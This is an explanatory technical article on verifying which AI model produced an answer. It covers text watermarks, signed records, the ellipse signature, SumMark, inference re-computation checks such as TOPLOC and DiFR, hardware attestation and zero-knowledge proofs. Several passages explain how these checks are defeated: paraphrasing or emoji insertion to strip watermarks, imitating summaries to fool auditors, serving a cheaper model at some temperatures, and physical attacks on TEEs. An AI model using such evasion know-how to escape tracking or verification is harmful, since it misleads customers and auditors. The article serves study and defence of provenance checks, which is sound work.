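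Light editing does little to remove the watermark. Suppose a 200-token answer has 160 green tokens, for a z of 8.5, and someone who doesn't know the key replaces 30% of the tokens at random. A token keeps its bias only if neither it nor the token before it has changed, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The expected green count falls to 100 + 0.49 · 60 ≈ 129, so z is still about 4.2. Replacing half the tokens lowers z to about 2.1, well below the threshold. A user can also disrupt the pattern during generation by asking the model to put an emoji after every word, then deleting the emojis. Each remaining word's green list was determined by an emoji that is no longer in the text.

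Paraphrasing a text with another model is easier than editing it by hand and does more damage to the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues answer that the attacker must use a weaker model, which makes the text worse, because someone with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked one. This seems too optimistic, because rephrasing an answer takes much less ability than finding it. A small open model that could never have solved a hard physics problem may still be able to reword the solution. In a long essay, though, a few sentences left unchanged can be enough to trigger the detector.

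### SynthID-Text and later work

The best-known watermark from a large company is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. According to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), most detection methods, including SynthID-Text's, use the green-list approach or something close to it. That paper studies watermarks with several layers, each with its own key and its own green share computed by the detector, and argues that the combined watermark works better when each layer is weaker. Researchers also still use the original scheme. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) analyses the same count of green tokens with the same kind of threshold.

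### Signed response records

A digital signature links data to its signer much more firmly than a watermark links an output to a model. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for a piece of data, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the data has changed.

A provider could sign a short record for every response. The record would contain hashes of the texts instead of the full texts. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same hash.

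| Field in the record | What the customer can compare it with | What a mismatch would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request | The request she sent | Someone changed it on the way, or added instructions |
| Hash of the response | The answer she received | Someone changed the answer |
| Time, and a random number she supplied | Her own clock and her own number | Someone replayed an old answer |
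| Model name | Nothing | |

Suppose a reseller alters one letter in an installation command that Claude wrote. If Anthropic had signed the original response, the altered command would not match the signed hash, and the customer could tell something was wrong before running it. If the reseller sent the customer's question to Qwen instead, it would have no Anthropic signature for the answer. The reseller could sign the record with its own key, but the customer would then have to trust the reseller about which model answered.

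A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Routers often convert requests between providers' formats, and an application may tidy up the answer before displaying it. Both change the hash, so the customer's software would need the exact text that the provider received and sent.

The weak point is the model name, which the signing program copies from a configuration file or a request. The signature is equally valid if the name is wrong, so an engineer who accidentally loads the wrong version will produce correctly signed false records. Song's objection from earlier applies here, since the signature proves only that the signer made the claim. Still, a provider that signed "Claude Opus 5" can't later deny making that claim. To tie the name to the weights, the key would have to be stored in hardware that checks which weights the machine has loaded.

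### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply the same idea to files. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that creates or edits an image attaches a signed list of statements, such as which tool made the image and what someone changed afterwards, together with a hash of the image. A viewer's software can check the signature and the hash, but the signed statements may still be false, as with a response record.

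An image file can store credentials alongside the picture, but plain text has no place for them. When a user copies an answer from a chat window into an email, the email gets only the characters, not any credentials the application stored with them. The pasted text then looks the same as text that never had credentials, so the recipient can infer almost nothing from their absence. A watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words. A PDF or word-processor file can carry credentials, but only while people pass on the file itself.

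### The ellipse signature

Two recent proposals aim at model identity itself. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, start from how nearly all current language models compute their final scores. Just before the end, the model has a list of d numbers, where d is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. A normalization step rescales the list so that, treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space, it always has the same length. All possible arrows therefore end on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere, which turns it into a high-dimensional ellipse:

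scores = A·x + b, with the length of x equal to 1

Here x is the normalized list, and A and b come from the model's last layer. Training gives every model its own A and b, so every model has its own ellipse.

In two dimensions, suppose model 1 stretches the first number by 3 and leaves the second alone, so its outputs (u, v) satisfy (u/3)² + v² = 1. Model 1 could have produced the output (1.5, 0.866), since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Model 2 stretches the first number by 2 instead, so its outputs satisfy (u/2)² + v² = 1. It could not have produced the same output, which gives 0.5625 + 0.75 ≈ 1.31.

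In real models the surface has thousands of dimensions, and an accidental match is extremely unlikely. Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs from four open models and measured their distance to each model's ellipse. The right model was always closest by several orders of magnitude. The method could also tell the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before training ended. The method needs the log-probabilities for only one token position, while the tests in the previous section need many answers.

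An attacker who has only the API would need a lot of money and computing time to forge the signature. The attacker must first collect enough outputs to work out the ellipse, and the number needed grows with d². At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, those outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest available model, about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker must then fit the ellipse, which takes time that grows with d⁶. The largest test had 256 dimensions. Extrapolating from there, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fitting would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-weight model, but they warn against taking the figure too seriously. They also say the protection falls far short of what cryptographers would normally demand, and someone may find a faster method.

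Using the signature on a commercial service is difficult for other reasons. The checker must recover all d numbers, so she needs log-probabilities for at least d tokens at the same position, far more than the top 20 that some endpoints return. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose log-probabilities an outsider could use, and only for a few models and with workarounds. The checker also needs A and b, which a company with a closed model would have to entrust to her. The signature is in the log-probabilities, so text copied without them doesn't carry it.

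The ellipse also depends only on the last layer, so a provider could retrain only the earlier layers without changing the ellipse. The provider has A and b, so it could presumably run a cheap model and adjust the scores until they fit the expensive model's ellipse. Anyone could do this with an open model. Finlayson and colleagues claim only that the method resists forgers who lack the weights, so it is more useful against a reseller than against the developer.

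A forger can also reuse genuine outputs by saving many lists of log-probabilities from the real model and arranging them so that their top tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Each list passes the check. The verifier could compare the lists with a database of everything the provider has ever produced, but this would take substantial resources. The verifier could also use a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from each list, then check whether the reconstructed texts fit together.

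### A watermark in the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the reasoning summary that a model shows alongside its answer. The method, SumMark, requires the provider's cooperation at the start. A trusted auditor gets access to each model the provider offers and uses a secret key to pick a different set of favoured tokens for each one. Each set covers about 30% of the vocabulary. For each model, the auditor then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes the model use its favoured tokens more often in its summaries. The provider switches on the adapter only for the summary, so that the answer doesn't change.

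To check a summary, the auditor counts the favoured tokens of the claimed model and computes

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. This resembles the earlier z, except that μ and σ come from measurements of the model. A threshold for each model limits false alarms to 1%. She can also compute Z for every registered model and pick the highest.

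Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested seven substitutions among four small models, three from the Qwen family and one Llama. The last column shows the best result from three classifiers trained to recognise the models from unmarked summaries.

| Subject of the summaries | Substitutions caught, average | Worst of the seven | Best classifier, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86.8% |
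| General questions | 97.5% | 87.4% | 54.4% |
| Code | 100% | 100% | 74.9% |

They also put SynthID in the summaries for comparison. On the mathematics questions, it caught between 0% and 10% of the substitutions, depending on the pair of models. This confirms that a mark shared by all models is nearly useless for telling them apart, but it doesn't count against SynthID-Text for its intended purpose of marking text as AI-generated.

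The quantization results are better than I expected from a method based on wording, but they vary between models. With some additional training for this purpose, SumMark flagged 8-bit copies of three of the models at least 91% of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, the rate was between 4% and 45%.

Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely affected detection. Translating the summary into a second language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%, and to 57% for the worst pair. A cheating provider can also collect genuine summaries and train a substitute model to imitate them. In the worst case, 63% of the imitations passed as genuine, so an auditor can't rely on the test against a provider determined to cheat.

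Even a perfect result would show only which model wrote the summary. A provider could have the claimed model write the summaries and a cheaper one write the answers, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out. The test also depends on the provider being unable to extract the key or the adapters, although the provider runs them on every request. The scheme seems best suited to a provider that wants to show it is honest or must take part under its contract. The largest model in the main tests had 7 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the scheme works as well on frontier models.

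### What the law requires

Legal requirements for marking AI outputs are further along than those for identifying the model that produced them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Many familiar services may therefore still be in their grace period in October 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

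A code of practice from June 2026 describes how to comply. It is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code covers text as well as images, audio and video, and its techniques include digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks. DLA Piper (2026) adds that providers should use at least two layers of marking for most content, because no single technique meets all the requirements. Layering makes particular sense for text, because metadata gets lost in copying and a watermark may be too weak to detect.

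None of this requires a provider to name the exact model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a detection tool should indicate whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They also state that providers need not keep a full provenance chain. The code does encourage signatories to add more information about where content came from, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, lists this measure as optional. (The guidelines are not binding, and when the European Commission (2026) approved the draft in July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.)

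The guidelines also exempt much of what coding assistants and agents produce. Source code, single words, a model's intermediate reasoning, and messages that only other machines read need no mark. If a router swapped the model behind a coding assistant, Article 50 would in most cases not cover the outputs.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) comes closer to requiring a model name. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as feasible, this must include the provider's name, the system's name and version number, and the time of creation. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. But the duty doesn't cover text, and the version number is again the provider's own statement.

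A European customer who pays for Claude and gets Qwen probably has a better case under ordinary consumer law. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. A court would have to decide whether the underlying model is one of them, but it seems to be the main thing a reseller of Claude sells. The customer would still have to show that the model was swapped, and a mark that complies with Article 50 wouldn't help her, because Qwen's text can carry one too.

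## Re-running samples and attesting the hardware

An outsider who relies on tests and marks has to infer what happened on the provider's machines, but can get more direct evidence with the provider's help. A verifier who has the model's weights can repeat the computation and compare the results, or special hardware can sign a statement about which program and weights it loaded. Both methods let the model keep using its usual floating-point arithmetic, in which the chip rounds every number to a fixed number of digits.

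### Why an honest re-run can fail to match

The simplest check is to run the claimed model on the same prompt and compare the outputs, but nondeterminism can make an honest provider fail. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper about cryptographic proofs, includes a small test that reran a fixed model on the same input 20 times on a GPU. Sixteen repeats matched the original token for token. The other four did not, so a verifier who required an exact match would have wrongly accused an honest provider in one-fifth of the repeats.

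Longer answers are less likely to match in full when re-run. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out differently, a 500-token answer matches in full only about 61% of the time, and the two texts diverge after the first mismatch. Verifiers therefore feed the prompt and the served answer into the model together and check each token given the served tokens before it, rather than generating a new answer. This also takes less computing time, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

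Differences between runs are less random than they look. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that GPU software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the job, which depends on how many requests share the batch. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and the way the model was split across chips stayed the same, even if the content of the neighbouring requests changed.

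He found one exception in some software for weights stored as integers, where parallel parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One quantized copy of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one piece of GPU software, but its results varied between runs with another.

A provider could therefore make exact checks possible by disclosing its hardware and software and recording the batch size, which is one extra number for each step of the computation. The verifier may not need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. He tested it mostly on single layers of Qwen3 4B, a small model, and once on a full pass through the model.

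### Making every run the same

A provider can instead use GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of these programs, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with the ones it wrote for its V4 models. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving systems vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted this approach, but most GPU programs would need rewriting to support it. LLM-42's own system generates tokens quickly without ensuring repeatability, checks them with a repeatable computation, and rolls back when the results differ.

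*Vosti* (2026) goes further and provides machine-checked proofs that batch size, caching and scheduling cannot change the scores its system computes for a request. The proofs assume, among other things, that the compiler, which translates the source code for the chip, works correctly.

If honest runs always agree exactly, verification needs no statistics. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes this way. Other machines repeat the computation, and a result that differs by even one bit counts as wrong. But many providers use several kinds of chips and their own software, and they may not want to disclose batch sizes. A verifier checking these providers has to accept small differences and decide how large a difference is suspicious.

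### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate values that linear probes also use. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them per token in its last hidden layer, or 131,072 for 32 tokens, which take up about 262 kilobytes. The provider keeps only the 128 largest values and their positions, compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint, about eight bytes per token, and sends it with the answer.

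The provider compresses the activations by fitting a polynomial through them. Suppose it kept only two, 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 3. The verifier runs her own copy of the model over the text and finds her largest activations, say 7.1 at position 2 and 12.9 at position 5. The line gives 7 and 13 at those positions, which is close enough. If the provider had used another model, her largest activations might be 6 at position 3 and 11 at position 8, where the line gives 9 and 19.

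TOPLOC's fingerprint changes only slightly when the activations change slightly, so the verifier can set a tolerance for rounding. An ordinary hash would not work because it changes completely if a single activation differs in its last digit.

In the TOPLOC paper's own evaluation, the method detected every unauthorized change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and it worked across several types of GPU. But Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC uses a single tolerance for all models, which is too loose to detect small deviations such as quantization. The problem seems to be the tolerance rather than the fingerprint, because when they trained a separate classifier on TOPLOC's measurements for each model, it detected 4-bit copies from a handful of tokens.

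### Checking only some of the answers

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a reasoning model using answers generated in batches on untrusted contributors' computers, which sent a fingerprint for each batch. Validators could check a batch up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated it, and could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample. The project rewarded contributors for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones.

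The sample has to be chosen after the contributor has sent all the fingerprints, or a cheat would do honest work only on the batches in the sample. If validators check each batch with probability q, they catch at least one of m fake batches with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If each fake batch has a q = 1% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 63% for 100 fake batches and over 99% for 500. A single fake will probably go undetected, so the penalty must be large enough to deter cheating. If faking a batch saves the contributor s and getting caught costs L, cheating is profitable on average when s > q·L. At q = 1%, the penalty must be at least 100 times the saving. A commercial provider would face such a penalty only if its contract included one or if the loss of reputation were that costly.

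### DiFR: the same model and the same dice

A fingerprint of the activations doesn't show how the provider picked each token from the model's probabilities. That step can go wrong even with the right weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

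Their main method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), covers this step too. A computer's random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. If the verifier knows the seed, she can repeat the draw. For every token i in the vocabulary, vLLM and most other modern serving systems compute

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. The server outputs the token with the highest z. With a suitable distribution for g, this gives each token exactly the probability it should have.

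The provider sends only the text, plus the seed if the customer didn't choose it. The verifier runs her copy of the model over the text, generates the same random numbers and finds the token she would have picked. Her measure of disagreement is

δ = z(her token) − z(served token)

Suppose her copy gives "river" a score of 2.0 and "stream" 1.5, the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and T is 1. Her totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so she expects "stream". An honest provider might compute scores of 2.01 and 1.49 because of rounding, but it would still output "stream", and δ would be 0. A 4-bit copy might compute scores of 2.4 and 1.4, for totals of 2.5 and 2.3, and output "river". Using her totals, δ would then be 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3.

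The verifier caps very large values of δ, so that one odd token can't dominate, and averages over many tokens. To decide what average is suspicious, she first measures honest runs on hardware she trusts. In most honest runs, over 98% of the served tokens matched the ones she expected. But with a minor fault, more than 95% often still matched, so she needs many tokens to tell a faulty run from an honest one.

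### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested three small open models, using about a million tokens per configuration. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The figures are AUROCs (AUCs for short) for distinguishing faulty batches of tokens from honest ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
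|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens kept in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A test can have an excellent AUC and still raise too many false alarms, so Karvonen and colleagues also report results for false-alarm rates up to 1%. On that stricter measure, the 4-bit copy scores 0.98 at 300 tokens and 1.00 at 1,000. Even with 10,000 tokens, the test detects the temperature change no better than guessing, because honest runs on different GPUs also differ from one another. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

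A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures only how surprising the tokens are on average under the claimed model. A dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. For instance, lowering the temperature to 0.89 made the output of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B about as surprising on average as the original model's, and the simpler test then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because the tokens no longer fit the seed.

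The results depend heavily on which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision with different inference software, the average δ was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. They judged 0.06 too large to count as harmless noise and left those runs out of the main results. That is defensible, but an honest provider that used the other software would then fail the test. The good detection rates apply to providers whose software behaves much like the verifier's.

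Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, and the verifier needs only one pass over each text she checks. However, the provider must accept or reveal seeds and tell the verifier exactly how its software samples. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. They suggest that Token-DiFR would work with it if the server also recorded how it chose each token.

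At temperature zero, sampling doesn't depend on random numbers, so nobody needs a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's looked like those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more. Two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

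Such a check can easily find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature zero and a substitute at the other temperatures, which most customers use.

### Checking a single short answer

Token-DiFR mostly tells a verifier about a large batch of answers. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, is better suited to a customer who doubts one short answer. For each token, the provider multiplies its list of activations, a, by a random matrix P that both sides know. This reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight. The verifier does the same with her own activations, â, and measures the distance

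d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a small d means the full lists were probably close too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR used two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy almost perfectly, and 16 tokens to do the same for the 8-bit storage of earlier tokens. The method doesn't need a seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record the fingerprints.

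The fingerprints are small. For Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.3 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit storage with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.6. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 32.

Both kinds of fingerprint show only that the claimed model would have these activations when reading this text, not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the claimed model over the finished text once to produce perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost the provider as much as honest service. That seems too optimistic, since by their own figures reading a text is three to five times as fast as writing it, so a cheating provider might still save more than half the cost.

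Checking the sampling as well solves this. INTELLECT-2's validators checked it alongside TOPLOC, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining their two methods for critical uses.

### Who can re-run a closed model

All these methods require the model's weights. Anyone with a suitable GPU can download Llama's weights and check a provider's answers, but only Anthropic and those it trusts with a copy of Claude's weights can check Claude's answers.

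Anthropic could use re-computation to find its own bugs, or to check other companies that run Claude on its behalf. It could also help a reseller's customer by testing whether Claude would have produced the answer she received, provided the reseller had passed on the seed and the full prompt. But if she suspects Anthropic itself of swapping the model, she would have to trust Anthropic to report the result honestly.

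An independent auditor could run the test on Anthropic's premises, with no copy of the weights leaving the building. The auditor would have to read customers' prompts and answers, and the customers would have to believe the auditor's report. (Proofs that require no weights on the verifier's side avoid this, at a much higher computing cost.)

Cai and colleagues concluded in a later version of their paper that nondeterminism defeats log-probability checks in production. They recommend protected hardware instead. DiFR's results suggest that their conclusion is too pessimistic when the verifier has the weights and uses a sensible tolerance, but it remains fair for an ordinary customer of a closed model.

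### From startup to a signed attestation

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a machine. The hardware encrypts the memory inside it and keeps other software out, including the machine owner's own software. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that runs in a TEE, using processors that can protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and an Nvidia GPU with a similar protected mode.

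1. The processor starts the virtual machine and computes a hash of the startup code and its settings. This hash is the measurement.
2. A program in the measured startup code checks the hash of the disk, which holds the rest of the operating system and the inference program.
3. The processor opens an encrypted channel to the GPU, so the machine's owner can't read or change the data on the way.
4. The inference program hashes the model's weights and compares the result with the hash registered for that model's name.
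5. The program generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the protected machine.
6. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the public key. This report is the attestation, and a certificate from the chip maker vouches for the signing key.
7. The client's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and confirms that the public key in the report is the one that secures her connection. Only then does it send her prompt.

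The client computes the expected measurement from published source code, or gets it from someone she trusts to compute it. The inference program therefore has to be public, but the weights can stay secret.

The report doesn't need to list the weights, because the measurement covers the startup code, the startup code checks the disk, and the program on the disk checks the weights. If one of these checks is missing, everything after it is unverified, although the report still looks valid.

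| What is missing | What a cheating provider could do |
|---|---|
| The disk check | Run an altered inference program |
| The weights check | Load an 8-billion-weight model under the name of the 70-billion one |
| A check of the program's settings | Load the right weights, then quantize them |
| The public key in the report | Show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another |

If a provider measures everything except the weights, the client knows that the unmodified inference program answered her, but not which model it ran, since the same program can run Llama 8B or Llama 70B.

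A correct hash of the weights does not show what precision the model ran at either. In the DiFR experiments, one startup option made vLLM run a full-precision model in 8 bits. A check of model identity therefore has to cover such options and, if identity is meant in the stricter sense, the system prompt and sampling settings too.

For an open model, anyone can compute what the hash should be. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the name as an alias for one fixed hash. A customer could then confirm that "Claude Opus 5" refers to the same weights today as last month, but not that Anthropic's safety evaluators tested those weights. If the evaluators published the hash of the model they tested, the customer could check that too.

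### When the answer leaves the protected machine

A direct encrypted connection to the protected machine prevents anyone in between from changing the answer. A customer who goes through a router has no such connection, so the router could change or replace the answer. The provider's attestation would remain valid, but it wouldn't show that the text she reads came from the attested machine.

The protected machine can fix this by using its private key to sign each answer together with the hashes of the request and the weights. This is the signed response record from the previous section, except that measured software has checked the weights instead of copying a name from a configuration file. The customer can verify the record no matter how many intermediaries handled the answer.

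She can also show it to a court or an investigator. A recording of an encrypted session wouldn't prove what the provider sent, because both ends share the same keys and she could have made up the provider's side.

### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

| | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
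| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

They consider the last row most important because providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token. At that rate, a provider would need about 3% more machines for the same traffic. Users would hardly notice an extra 11 milliseconds before the first word.

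These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model on one GPU. Serving 64 requests at once produced only about eight times as many tokens per second as serving one, so something other than the GPU may have been limiting the speed, which would hide some of the overhead. A frontier model also runs on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the test didn't measure the overhead of protecting those exchanges.

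### Who offers it

The hardware is on the market, but the largest providers don't yet use it to let customers check which model answered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, but neither company's model API offers customer-verifiable inference on them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference at all. The review didn't cover smaller hosts, which may offer it.

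None of the four issues a certificate that ties an answer to its prompt and the weights. The closest thing Ansari found is a signature that Anthropic attaches to Claude's reasoning. When a developer sends the reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic's server uses the signature to check that Claude wrote it. Outsiders can't use it to verify the answer.

Ansari estimates that large providers could offer attested inference within two or three years, and that the obstacle is their product decisions, not missing technology. Ansari expects certificates for individual answers to take longer, perhaps five to ten years. That seems slow for what is mostly adding a signature to an attested machine, but Ansari chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

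### Whom the customer has to trust

With re-computation, the customer relies on a verifier who has the weights and reports honestly. The verifier must also have a faithful record of what the provider served, because a provider that chooses which answers to submit can leave out the fake ones.

Attestation replaces this with trust in the hardware, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. It is reliable only if the chip maker keeps its signing keys secret and issues no certificates for fake chips, its firmware (the built-in software that enforces the protection) has no exploitable flaws, and nobody tampers with the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks.

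How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. A reseller that rents a protected machine from Google can't open the case, so its customers can trust the attestation a good deal. A company that runs its own data centers has all the access such an attack requires. Its attestation is still good evidence against accidents, rogue employees without access to the hardware, and low-budget cheating. But a large company or a government with enough at stake could pay for the attack. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms in the review as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

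## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model ran

Customers of a closed model can't rerun it to check an answer, and an attestation requires them to trust the chip maker. A cryptographic proof of inference avoids both problems. The provider publishes a short value that commits it to a specific set of weights, and later attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone can check the proof against the published value on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights. The main drawback is that generating the proof currently takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

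### Commitments, provers and verifiers

The provider is the prover, and the customer, or anyone who checks for her, is the verifier. The published value is a commitment. It has to be binding, meaning the provider can't later find other weights that match it. For a closed model it should also be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it.

A common way to commit to a lot of data is a Merkle tree. The provider splits the data into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, which is the commitment. To reveal one block later, it sends the block and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the final hash. With a million blocks, that takes only 20 neighbouring hashes.

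The claim to prove is that the committed weights give this output for this prompt. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), Anthropic designed its prototype, FlashProve, to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the verifier accepts an honest proof.
- Soundness: a provider can't get a false claim accepted, except with a negligible probability.
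- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the weights stay secret.
- Succinctness: checking the proof is much less work than the original computation.

Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a zkSNARK if the prover can send it as a single message, without a dialogue.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, usually a matrix A of activations by a matrix B of weights. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest provider claims that the last number is 51.

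The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 5), after the provider has stated its result. She computes

B·r = (45, 61), and then A·(B·r) = (167, 379)

and compares this with the claimed product times r, which is (167, 384). The second numbers differ, so the claim is false. The correct C would have given (167, 379).

She has caught the error without multiplying A by B. For n × n matrices, this check, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. With n = 5,120, that is 79 million instead of 134 billion.

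An unlucky choice of r can hide an error. Proof systems make this very unlikely by doing all arithmetic modulo a large prime p, meaning that numbers start again from zero when they reach p. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/p.

*Maverick* (2026) uses delegated matrix products to build a practical service. The client does the checking, and the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. But the client must also store and compute part of the model, so the method is better suited to open models.

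### The sumcheck protocol

The simple check uses B, which the owner of a closed model wants to keep secret. The sumcheck protocol reduces the same claim to a single number that depends on the weights.

It starts by treating each matrix as if it had more rows and columns than it does. Number the two rows 0 and 1, and draw a straight line through them. "Row 3" is then (1 − 3) · row 0 + 3 · row 1, and columns work the same way. With the matrices from before, the protocol runs as follows:

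1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say row 3 and column 5. Row 3 of C is −2 · (19, 22) + 3 · (43, 50) = (91, 106), and its entry in column 5 is −4 · 91 + 5 · 106 = 166. One number now stands for all four entries of C.
2. If C is the product of A and B, the same number comes from row 3 of A, which is (7, 8), and column 5 of B, which is (10, 12). Indeed, 7 · 10 + 8 · 12 = 166.
3. The prover draws lines through these pairs too, 7 + k and 10 + 2k, and sends their product, g(k) = 70 + 24k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
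4. She picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198. All that remains is to check that A has 11 in row 3 and column 4, and that B has 18 in row 4 and column 5, since 11 · 18 = 198.

A prover that had claimed 171 instead of 166 would need a different polynomial in step 3. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of k, so a random k almost always leaves the prover with a false claim about A or B. In a sum with 5,120 terms, steps 3 and 4 repeat 13 times, halving the number of terms each time.

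The prover must then show that the committed weights give 18 at that point. It expands the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them, so that changing even one weight changes more than half of the stored symbols in its block. A modest number of random spot checks is then enough to catch a provider that uses different weights.

The 11 comes from the activations, which are the output of the previous layer. The verifier now has a claim about that layer, which the protocol handles in the same way. Solberg (2026) describes how claims in *Sable*, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, pass backward from the output to the first layer. There the verifier can check them against the tokens of the prompt, which it already knows.

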